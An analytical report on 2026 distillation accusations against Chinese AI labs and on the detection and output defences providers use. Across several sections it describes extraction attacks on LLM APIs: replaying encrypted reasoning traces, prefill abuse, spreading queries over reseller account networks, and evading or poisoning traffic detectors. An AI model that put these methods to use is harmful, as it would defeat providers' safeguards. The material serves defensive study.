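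Anthropic argues that the content differs from normal use. A prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning is harmless, and many customers might send something like it. Tens of thousands of variations of that prompt, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, are much harder to explain as normal use. This argument is reasonable for the most repetitive traffic but weaker for coding, which made up much of the two largest campaigns, because programmers also use Claude heavily for their own work.

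The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for internal software development. A MiniMax engineer's name in the metadata could therefore come from that work or from distillation, both of which break Anthropic's rules. A high number of requests does not distinguish between them either, because an agent can make dozens of requests during one task.

### What outsiders can check

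Outsiders can check that the method of recovering hidden reasoning works. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, an August 2026 paper described by Tom's Hardware, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. They reported the weakness to the companies and afterwards could no longer repeat the attack. OpenAI confirmed that outside researchers had reported real attack paths to it.

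The paper shows that Moonshot could have done what Anthropic and OpenAI describe, but not that it did. The researchers ran their test in early July, the same week that OpenAI says the first, low-volume activity occurred. So some of that early activity may have come from researchers, but this would not explain the thousands of users later in the month.

The operators' identities are much harder to check. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming people associated with Moonshot. Companies have reasons to withhold such evidence because publishing it could expose customers' data and show copiers which traces to remove, but without it readers must rely on the word of competitors. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China, and argues in its February post that distillation strengthens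 the case for them.

The three companies and three agencies making these accusations may partly be repeating the same observations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories and the authorities, and OpenAI passed its findings to an industry body and the government. The agencies may have intelligence of their own, but they haven't published it.

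The most independent evidence comes from people close to the accused companies. Z.AI has delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to The Business Times, which adds that the safeguards have also slowed Moonshot. Such safeguards would be unlikely to delay a company that was not using other companies' outputs. However, the source is anonymous, and both companies also face a new American rule that limits their access to computing power abroad.

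These reports don't show that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects anti-distillation measures to affect post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks, and so to delay intermediate releases first. He distinguishes these from flagship models, which depend on large pretraining runs that build a model's basic abilities and need a lot of computing power.

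### Replies and countercharges

Moonshot has responded to the most prominent accusation. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in July 2026 that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, which the company had released the week before. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that the model's gains came from original changes to its architecture, not from distillation.

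As the press reports it, this denial concerns the source of K3's performance. It doesn't address whether Moonshot sent requests to Claude through false accounts, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's description of the traffic. K3 could also have benefited from both a better architecture and distilled data. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, initially said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither Moonshot nor Z.AI immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment in November.

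A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American measures as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation". It attributes them to unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. This is an academic view, not an official reply from Beijing, and it addresses American motives more than the records of who sent which queries.

Other critics accuse the Americans of hypocrisy. American developers trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without permission, and authors and publishers have sued several of them. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, accepts that foreign distillation affects national security but says the question of who ultimately owns the data in AI systems is fraught.

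American companies have also trained on other companies' outputs. Engadget, citing OpenAI, reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. The joint advisory lists xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied. Asia Times reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, used synthetic data from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, to start post-training its Inkling model. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot chose to release Kimi K2.5's weights.

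These countercharges undermine the idea that unauthorised distillation is a uniquely Chinese strategy, and they make it harder for American companies to argue that training on someone else's text without consent is theft. They don't make Anthropic's figures less accurate.

### The legal position

A provider's simplest legal claim against a copier is breach of contract. Its terms of service forbid customers from using the model's answers to train competing models, and anyone who opens an account accepts those terms. But the account holder may be a reseller using a false name, and a judgment from an American court may be hard to enforce in China.

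Copyright offers providers little help. US copyright protects only works with a human author, so it usually doesn't cover text that a model generates by itself. Providers' terms also commonly assign customers any rights in the answers they receive.

Two other American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the main law against hacking, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act, may be hard to apply because a copier typically logs in through an account and receives answers that the provider sends willingly. A provider would probably have a stronger case over encrypted reasoning traces, which it has taken steps to keep secret. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. In its memorandum on the subject, NSTM-4,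 the office treats foreign distillation as a threat to national security and considers both laws inadequate for extraction on this scale, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026).

The main proposal in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would have the Secretary of State identify foreign companies that extract the abilities of closed American models and publish their names in a list of attackers. According to FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, the government could then sanction these companies or add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The bill as introduced exempts training that follows the model owner's terms of service or other contract.

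Critics object to this reliance on terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. 何 reports that they would rather define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also worry that the government could list a company largely on the word of its American competitors, and want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. Such a summary would partly solve the problem outsiders now have in judging the accusations.

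The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged the federal government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other bills, on chips and chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill.

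As of mid-October, the administration had not put any Chinese maker of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). A week later, two members of the House introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would direct NIST to agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and to develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. The bill sets no deadline for developing those standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

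## Can scraping be spotted in the traffic?

A provider can usually spot a scraper who sends thousands of similar requests from one account. Scraping is much harder to spot when the scraper spreads ordinary-looking requests over thousands of accounts, because no single account stands out by volume or wording. Sign-up checks and per-account limits make this kind of scraping more expensive, but a provider has to look at many accounts together to detect it.

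### Opening an account

A provider can ask for a phone number, a payment card or proof that a business exists before it opens an account. Anthropic says copiers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has strengthened verification for all three. Stricter checks also affect honest applicants, and a student or an independent researcher may find it harder to produce convincing documents than a well-funded copier.

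Under a regional limit, the provider refuses customers from certain countries, based on their internet address, billing address or ownership. This stops a laboratory that connects from its own offices, but not one that buys access from a reseller abroad. Anthropic calls the resellers' networks "hydra clusters" and says a new account replaces each one it bans. Against these networks, sign-up checks mainly raise the price of an account.

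### Limits on each account

Rate limits often follow a rule called the token bucket. (These tokens are permits to send a request, not pieces of text.) Each account has a bucket that holds up to b permits. Every request uses one, and the system adds new ones at a rate r until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the system rejects or delays further requests. In a time t, one account can therefore send at most

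b + rt

requests, and N accounts can send N(b + rt). With a capacity of 50 and a refill rate of one a minute, a customer can send 50 requests at once and 1,490 in the first day. A quota caps the total over a longer period, such as a month, and someone with more accounts can multiply it in the same way.

Under the same rule, the number of accounts a scraper needs is its target number of answers divided by b + rt. With the example limit, 370 accounts could collect 16 million answers in 30 days. If the provider halved the refill rate, the scraper would need about 740. The campaigns of 2026 used far more accounts than that.

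| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories' use of Claude, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | about 670 in all |
| Moonshot's relayed requests to Claude, over ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 a day |
| Suspected extraction from OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | about 4 in all |

At the example limit, the 5,380 accounts in the second row could have sent about 78 million requests in ten days, about 260 times as many as they did. To halve the number they sent, the provider would have had to limit each account to fewer than three requests a day, which would make the service useless to almost everyone.

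These are averages, and some accounts probably sent far more than others. In the campaign that Anthropic reported in February, Moonshot sent over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. A tighter limit might have slowed that campaign, but it would also have slowed programmers, whose coding agents can make thousands of requests in a few weeks.

Bot detection looks for signs that a program is operating an account, such as impossibly fast typing or a browser that lacks normal features. It can protect a chat app, which is meant for people, but it helps little at an API, where nearly every honest customer also uses a program. It also fails when the people sharing a subscription type their own requests.

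### Linking the accounts

If a provider can tell that many accounts have one operator, it can make them share one bucket. The most they can send then falls from N(b + rt) to b + rt, however many accounts the operator opens.

A provider can find such groups by treating accounts as points and drawing a line between any two that share a payment card, a device, an internet address or an unusual pattern of timing. Accounts joined by many lines probably belong together. A shared payment card is much stronger evidence than a shared internet address, because few strangers share a card but a whole university may share an address. If one shared sign were enough, a scraper who used the university's network would be linked to every student on it. A careful provider therefore looks for several independent signs before acting.

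The queries themselves can also link accounts. *FDINet* (2023), which covers attacks on neural networks, measures how far the features of incoming queries deviate from those of the training data. Queries from the same extraction strategy deviated in similar ways, so its detector can use this similarity to find accounts working together. Anthropic says it has built tools to identify coordinated accounts, and classifiers that recognise attempts to draw out a model's reasoning. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either.

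Linking works less well against resellers, because they mix scraping with other customers' requests. A provider that limits or bans the whole network also affects those customers, some of whom may not know the reseller broke the rules.

### The first query detectors

Other detectors look for what the queries have in common, regardless of who sent them. The early ones protected image classifiers and are now mainly of historical interest, but later detectors build on their idea of analyzing a series of queries together instead of each one alone.

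*PRADA* (2018) starts from the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Distances between honest customers' images should follow a similar pattern. Attackers at the time often made new images by altering earlier ones in steps of a fixed size, so many of the distances between their images were almost equal.

For each new image, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same class. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a score between 0 and 1. A low score means the distances don't fit a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm if the score is below a set threshold.

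On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a model that recognises traffic signs, it missed one attack at the lower thresholds. A higher threshold caught that attack after 440 queries but caused many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached. An attacker who knew the method could also hide by adding dummy queries. The PRADA paper estimates that this would take at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as the attack itself needs.

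Attackers soon had an easier way round PRADA. *D-ADD* (2025) finds that PRADA is insensitive to attacks such as KnockoffNets, which send existing images from other collections. The attacker hasn't altered these images, so there is no fixed step to detect.

SEAT, from 2021, looks for accounts that send suspiciously many similar queries. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), it uses a similarity encoder, a model that turns each query into a list of numbers so that queries can be compared. In its original tests on images, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of honest accounts, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

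Neither PRADA nor SEAT transfers well to text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied both in their original form to language model queries. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of honest users, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of honest users.

### Comparing whole windows of traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong propose a detector that needs no examples of attacks. It compares a window of recent queries with past queries the provider believes to be honest. The window can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service, so it may contain both scraping and normal use.

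An encoder first turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of how much two sets of points differ. Let k be a similarity score that is close to 1 for queries with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for very different ones. For queries x in the new window and y in the honest reference set,

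MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x′ and y′ are other queries from the same set as x and y. If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, a query is on average as similar to the other set as to its own, and the result is close to zero. For example, if the average similarity is 0.60 within each set and 0.60 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.20 = 0. If a scraper's queries raise the similarity within the new window to 0.64 and lower the similarity between the sets to 0.55, it is 0.64 + 0.60 − 1.10 = 0.14.

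The detector sets its threshold by comparing 1,000 pairs of honest windows and taking the value that 95% of the results stay below. It then compares each new window with 20 honest ones and raises an alarm if the average result is above the threshold. With a single comparison, the detector wrongly flagged 5.3% of honest windows, about what a 95% threshold should give. Averaging 20 comparisons reduced this to 0.3%.

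The main test used windows of 1,500 queries and 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries included generated medical questions, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included medical questions that people had asked a chatbot, film reviews and news articles. The researchers mixed the two in different proportions and adapted six older methods to the same setting. The table shows the share of windows flagged by MMD and three of the older methods, including Mahalanobis distance, which scores each query by its distance from the centre of the normal queries.

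| Detector | No attack (false alarms) | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

MMD has by far the lowest false-alarm rate, but its detection rate at a 5% share, which averaged 59.0%, varied widely. It caught every window with templated reading-comprehension questions, but only 4% of those that mixed Wikipedia text with ordinary questions from either of two question-answering datasets.

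The detector needs large windows when attack queries make up a small share of the traffic. On five of the pairings, with a 5% share of attack queries, detection fell from 74.4% with windows of 1,500 queries to 1.2% with windows of 100. An account in Moonshot's relaying campaign sent about six requests a day, so it would take about nine months to fill a window of 1,500. Pooling the whole service's traffic fills windows faster but dilutes the attack. The campaign sent about 30,000 requests a day, so at a provider that handled ten million a day, only four or five queries in each window would have belonged to it. The detector is therefore most useful after the provider has linked the accounts, which in this case would have filled 20 windows a day by themselves.

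### Attackers who adapt

Liu, Guo and Dong also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and picks queries that look more like honest traffic. In the one setting they tried, this lowered detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but detection stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. It also lowered the copy's accuracy at judging film reviews from 76% to 67%. The researchers say stronger attackers could do better, for instance by paraphrasing their queries.

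An attacker can also contaminate the reference set by scraping before the provider starts monitoring. When 1% of the reference queries came from the attack, detection of windows containing 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% of the reference queries came from the attack, the detector flagged only 0.3% of those windows, because they now matched the reference, and it flagged 62.7% of honest windows. This could realistically happen to any provider that has been scraped for months without noticing. Liu, Guo and Dong recommend starting with queries the provider has good reason to trust and recalibrating as customers' habits change.

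A later benchmark by an overlapping team, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found a more serious weakness in MMD. The benchmark tested MMD on two attacks, each with 1,000 queries in batches of 50. MMD flagged every batch from the first attack, which used templates and follow-up questions to expand three starting questions into about a thousand. It flagged no batches from the second, which drew its queries from a fixed pool, four-fifths of which were real prompts people had sent to chatbots.

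A likely reason for the failure is that a detector that reads only queries can't distinguish someone copying the model from a customer when both ask the same questions. Moonshot's alleged relaying of customers' requests would have produced this kind of traffic. The small batches probably don't explain the failure, because in the earlier paper MMD still caught nearly all windows that consisted entirely of attack queries, even when the windows held only 100 queries.

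Natural questions don't always produce a worse copy. With one pair of models, the student trained on answers to the pool's questions averaged 61.1% across six tests, against 59.1% for the student from the detectable attack. With another pair, the detectable attack produced the better student, at 63.3% against 57.6%. MMD raised no false alarms in this benchmark, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested it on only four honest batches. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would still pass that test one time in sixteen.

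### Sharing indicators, and who pays for mistakes

Companies can also link accounts across services by sharing indicators, which are details such as an internet address or a prompt template that others can search for in their own logs. If two companies each see a few hundred small accounts using the same template from the same addresses, each has more reason to treat its own accounts as a group.

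Companies can disguise a personal detail by sharing only its hash, a scrambled value that is always the same for the same original. This gives limited protection to details such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Sharing also spreads errors. If one company wrongly lists a customer as a scraper, that customer may lose access to several services at once and never learn which company made the mistake.

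The detector is especially likely to flag researchers. One attack that MMD caught every time put questions from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension test, into a fixed template, and someone measuring a model's performance on SQuAD would send much the same text. Businesses that sort thousands of customer complaints with one prompt also send many repetitive requests. The detector only identifies unusual traffic, so the provider still has to find out why it is unusual.

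For that reason, an alarm is a poor basis for an automatic ban. A provider could slow the accounts and ask the customer what they are doing. It could also register large research projects in advance. Liu, Guo and Dong call for human review before enforcement and a clear way to appeal. They also warn that monitoring raises privacy concerns unless providers limit what they collect, who can see it and how long they keep it. These limits can make detection harder, because slow scraping only shows up in records that cover a long period.

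### How a smaller company can test its own endpoint

A company that runs a tax-advice chatbot might receive 5,000 requests a day. Someone who wanted 10,000 answers in a month, the number Jiang used to train a student model, would send about 333 a day, or 6% of the traffic. The same campaign would be too small a share of a frontier laboratory's traffic to notice. The smaller company's traffic would also fill more than 100 windows of 1,500 queries in that month, giving it many chances to notice the scraping.

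The company can start by testing the detector on its stored queries, since Liu, Guo and Dong have released their code and their procedure needs no access to the model. The company sets aside a fifth of its trusted queries, calibrates the detector on the rest, and mixes test queries into the set-aside portion at shares from 5% to 100%. The test queries should include natural tax questions as well as templated ones, since a detector that catches only templates will miss a careful copier. The honest queries should include those of its heaviest customers. To be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the company needs about 300 separate windows of honest queries with no alarms, which amounts to 450,000 queries, or three months of its traffic.

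A live test shows whether the other defences work. Staff or hired testers try to open accounts as strangers would, and record how many they can get with one payment card or phone number. They then send requests slowly from all the accounts, staying within the limits. If the company rents its model from a larger provider, it should get written permission first, because the provider may mistake the test for real scraping. The company can also send the test accounts' requests to a dummy model that returns fixed answers, since the detector checks only the queries.

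The testers should count how many answers they collect before the company closes their accounts, and how many honest customers it blocks during the test. They should then repeat the test knowing all the limits and thresholds. If they still reach 10,000 answers, the company can tighten its sign-up checks, use more signs to link accounts or lower its alarm threshold, and test again.

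## Can a provider make its answers less useful for training a copy?

Providers can make their answers somewhat less useful for training a copy, mainly by keeping the model's reasoning traces away from copiers. Anthropic and OpenAI both report large falls in the reasoning that copiers can extract, although each company measured its own defences. Changing the answers themselves looks less promising, because customers receive the same text as copiers, and changes that make it worse for training tend to make it worse for customers too.

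### Returning less

The simplest defence is to leave out of the answers any information that most customers can do without. Many providers have restricted token probabilities because copiers can use them to extract the model. Customers who used the probabilities to flag doubtful answers for human review now need another method.

Some providers have also removed prefill, which lets the user write the opening of an answer for the model to continue. A programmer might prefill a bracket so that the answer arrives in the format her software expects. A copier could cut off an answer where it goes wrong and have the model continue from that point. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek still supports prefill, but Claude models from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards do not.

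Reasoning traces are more useful than either of these for training a copy. OpenAI shows users only summaries of its reasoning models' traces, and Anthropic began summarising traces with Claude 4. Google at first showed Gemini's traces in full but soon hid them, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects.

Jiang found that withholding a model's working makes a student model trained on its answers worse at mathematics but not at programming. Providing a summary of the working reveals more than withholding it entirely, so it probably offers less protection than Jiang's result suggests.

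Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Anthropic's Claude Code revealed two more defences. The system summarised the reasoning between tool calls, and it silently added descriptions of invented tools to the system prompt. A student model trained on recordings of such sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

### Tying a trace to its conversation

Encryption alone did not keep traces secret, because copiers could move an encrypted trace into a new conversation and have a model write it out. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers had also found weaknesses in trace protection and disclosed them to the providers, which then closed the routes the researchers had used.

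The remedy is to make a trace useless outside the conversation that produced it. For example, the server can hash all the messages so far and seal the hash inside the encrypted trace. When the trace comes back with the next request, the server hashes the messages it has just received. If a copier has pasted the trace into another conversation or changed an earlier message, the two hashes differ and the server discards the trace. The server can check the account in the same way.

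OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, tie each reasoning trace to the conversation history. OKDIARIO reports that if someone rewrites an earlier message, the system drops the reasoning that came after it, and that older models with weaker protections can no longer read the new models' traces. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that OpenAI limits the reuse of traces between organisations.

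Anthropic calls its version "preserved thinking". According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, new API accounts can't edit the messages, tools or system prompt around a trace partway through a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every API account. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that "new" accounts are those opened since 31 August, and that only the organisation that made the original request can use a trace from Sonnet 5.5.

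Developers have honest reasons to edit earlier messages. An agent that has worked for hours may have to shorten its history to fit the model's limits, or swap one set of tools for another. Anthropic accepts that such edits are legitimate and offers other ways to make them, but some developers have had to change their software.

### What the companies measured

Anthropic reported on 12 October that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract from Claude was "10 to 100 times lower" than before, a fall of 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic credits the limits on moving traces and two other groups of measures, which The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes: a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to draw out reasoning, and a set of bans, usage caps and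 charges for blocked requests.

Anthropic's charges for blocked requests, which began on 24 September, make extraction more expensive because it takes many attempts. If one request in 100 succeeds, the copier pays for one request per trace when blocked requests are free, and for 100 when they are all charged. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests where it estimates that the filter's false positive rate is below 0.1%. Even at that rate, a provider receiving ten million legitimate requests a day could wrongly block up to 10,000 of them, and some of those customers would pay for an answer they never got.

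Anthropic's figure comes from its own traffic, so the attackers were real and had money at stake. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so a copier who learned to look like an ordinary customer would go uncounted, making the defence look more effective than it is. KultureGeek points out that nobody independent has audited the figures, and that the fall doesn't show whether copiers have given up or moved to other providers. Anthropic had internal and external teams attack the classifier and fixed the weaknesses they found. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

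The benefit also depends on how much copiers collected before the defences. Someone who used to collect 100 billion reasoning tokens could still collect between 1 and 10 billion. Ten billion is about half of what went into fine-tuning Olmo 3, so it would still be useful. The defences can't recover what copiers already have. Anthropic says Z.AI drew on leading American models' cyber skills to build GLM-5.3, which a US government centre judged the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

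OpenAI ran a controlled test in which six attacker models automatically tried to extract reasoning from the system, adapting to its replies. They had only the access a customer would have. Asianet Newsable gives the average success rates.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
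| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Binding mainly protects earlier reasoning, because a copier has to bring that reasoning back from somewhere. It can't protect reasoning the model is producing during the attack, which may explain why the second rate fell less. For current reasoning, OpenAI relies more on training the model to refuse and on classifiers that check both the request and the output. The output check covers whatever the model sends to its tools, since the model could write its reasoning into a search query. OpenAI also added a check that holds back streamed text if it might expose reasoning.

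These rates are more reassuring for distillation than they would be for attempts to extract a dangerous recipe, where one success may be enough. A copier who wanted 10,000 traces would have needed about 44,000 attempts at a success rate of 22.9%, but would need about 1.1 million at 0.9% and 5 million at 0.2%. Attempts on that scale give the provider far more chances to notice the accounts making them.

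However, OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and compared a new model under new safeguards with an old model under old ones. The results therefore don't show how much each change contributed. An average can hide one strong attacker. If five of the six attacker models always failed and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time, the average would still be 0.2%. The rates also don't show how often the safeguards stop honest requests, or what skilled people could do with months of work. In the autumn, OpenAI still had to extend the same protections to versions of its models that partners host.

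RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to deter copiers, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the copies much worse, because the incentives to distil remain. This is compatible with Anthropic's figures, since copiers who keep trying may still gain less from distillation. The reported delay to Z.AI's next model suggests that gaining less has consequences for a copier.

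### Altering the answers

Another group of defences leaves the answer visible but changes it so that a student learns less. Suppose q is the altered way of answering. The provider's objective is then to

maximise L(student trained on q), subject to U(q) ≥ u

L is the trained student's loss on the tasks the copier cares about, and a higher loss means a worse student. U measures how useful the answers are to customers, for example by the share of mathematics problems the model solves. The lowest usefulness the provider will accept is u.

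A provider can't solve this directly, because it would have to train a new student for every possible q. Antidistillation sampling (ADS), which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, approximates a solution one token at a time. Let T(v | cₜ) again be the probability that the teacher gives to token v after the text cₜ. At ordinary settings, ADS instead picks tokens with probabilities proportional to

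T(v | cₜ) · exp(λ · H(v | cₜ))

H estimates how much the token would harm a student that learned it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. If λ is 0, the teacher answers normally.

To estimate H, the provider needs a stand-in for the student, since it can't see the copier's. It takes a small model of its own, works out which slight change to the parameters would raise that model's loss fastest, and makes a second version with the change. H is high for tokens that the worsened version considers more likely than the original does:

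H(v | cₜ) = [log P′(v | cₜ) − log P(v | cₜ)] / ε

P is the original small model's probability, P′ is the worsened version's, and ε is the size of the change. A student model trained on such tokens should change in roughly the same harmful direction.

In the earlier example, the teacher continued "The login page has a" with "flaw" 60% of the time, "bug" 30% and "weakness" 10%. Suppose the factor exp(λ · H) is 0.5 for "flaw", 1 for "bug" and 3 for "weakness". Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.3 for all three words, so the teacher now uses each a third of the time. The customer loses nothing here because all three words fit the sentence, but in a long calculation a similar shift can lead to a wrong sum.

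Other methods alter the answer at a different stage. DOGe fine-tunes the teacher to produce altered answers directly. Trace rewriting lets the teacher finish its reasoning normally, then changes the text before anyone sees it. Jiang describes a simpler variant in which a second model paraphrases the answer, lightly or heavily, so that the student learns from a noisier version of the teacher's answer. But a paraphrase must keep the correct steps to remain useful to customers, and the student can learn from those steps.

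### How strong a copier did the tests assume?

Libon and colleagues studied ADS with a teacher of about 7 billion parameters, a student of about 3 billion and 5,231 school mathematics problems. They focused on settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of the test problems. In that range, ADS lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. This is a better trade-off than adding plain randomness to the answers, but few customers would pay for a model that makes so many extra mistakes.

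The copier can also recover some of the accuracy the student lost by deleting the repetitive passages that ADS often produces. A program can do this without extra queries or knowledge of the defence, and it raised the student's accuracy significantly at every defence strength in that range.

Earlier tests had missed this because they assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. According to Libon and colleagues, the published tests of ADS, DOGe and several trace-rewriting methods mostly follow this pattern, as does Jiang's benchmark. They argue that a claim to have stopped distillation means little unless it specifies three things about the copier:

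- the query budget, or how many requests the copier can send
- the data budget, or how many different questions the copier has
- the interface profile, which covers what the copier can send (such as a prefill), how the provider processes the answer, and what comes back.

The two budgets differ because good questions are hard to produce, while repeating one takes only another request. A copier with 5,000 mathematics problems and their solutions can discard each wrong answer and ask again. If every try had an independent 70% chance of being right, three tries would produce correct answers to about 97% of the problems, though some of those answers might still contain harmful steps. A customer who asks one question and doesn't know the solution can't filter out wrong answers this way, so the defence may harm honest users more than the copier it targets.

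Libon and colleagues repeated their test with extra queries and with prefill, and concluded that such small, realistic changes can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works. They did not look for the strongest possible attack. Allouah and colleagues had the student give more weight to the traces it could learn most from, and also found that such defences protect much less than the usual tests suggest.

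Cleaning the traces doesn't always help the copier. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested copiers who paraphrased the rewritten traces before training on them. This made the student even worse than training on the rewritten traces directly, because paraphrasing further damaged the structure of the reasoning. The result counts in favour of trace rewriting, but a copier who saw the student's score fall would stop paraphrasing. A provider should therefore judge its defence by the best student any tested copier can train.

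### Proving the copying afterwards

A watermark may later help to prove where a model's training data came from, though it does not stop copying. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position in the text, and the model being copied slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count how often the text uses words from the favoured half.

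Ordinary text of 1,000 tokens contains about 500 from the favoured half, and chance rarely moves the count by more than about 30. A watermarked text might contain 600. A student model trained on such text may learn a weaker form of the bias and produce, say, 52% instead of 50%. In 1,000 tokens, that would be only 20 extra favoured tokens, which is within the range of chance. In 10,000 tokens, it would be 200 extra, four times the typical chance variation, so an investigator who can query the suspect model at length may still detect it.

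It's uncertain whether the habit survives in practice. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on image generators, warns that ordinary watermarks may not survive fine-tuning or retraining, and that they protect nothing until someone discovers the copying. The trace-rewriting paper also tested three ways to remove a watermark: paraphrasing the traces, deleting the tokens around every equals sign, and using a training method designed to scrub watermarks out. The last method also made the student much less accurate, so removing a watermark can make the copy less useful.

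If watermarks did survive, they would strengthen the weakest part of the accusations against Chinese companies, the link between the answers collected and a particular model. But a watermark wouldn't prove that a company had taken the answers directly from the provider. People post chatbots' answers all over the web, and a company that trained on web pages could pick up a watermark without opening an account. A watermark also wouldn't show how much the answers had improved the model.

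### Altering answers in secret

In September, the American security agencies advised providers to vary their answers to suspected copiers, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct conclusions by different routes and make the style inconsistent. They also said providers could move these users to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security.

Secrecy makes it harder for a copier to adapt. If a request is visibly blocked, the copier knows at once and can reword it until it passes. A copier who doesn't know about the change may train on poor data for weeks. But an honest customer who triggers the filter won't know either. The programmer who asks about her login page might get a review from a weaker model, miss a serious flaw and have no reason to seek a second opinion.

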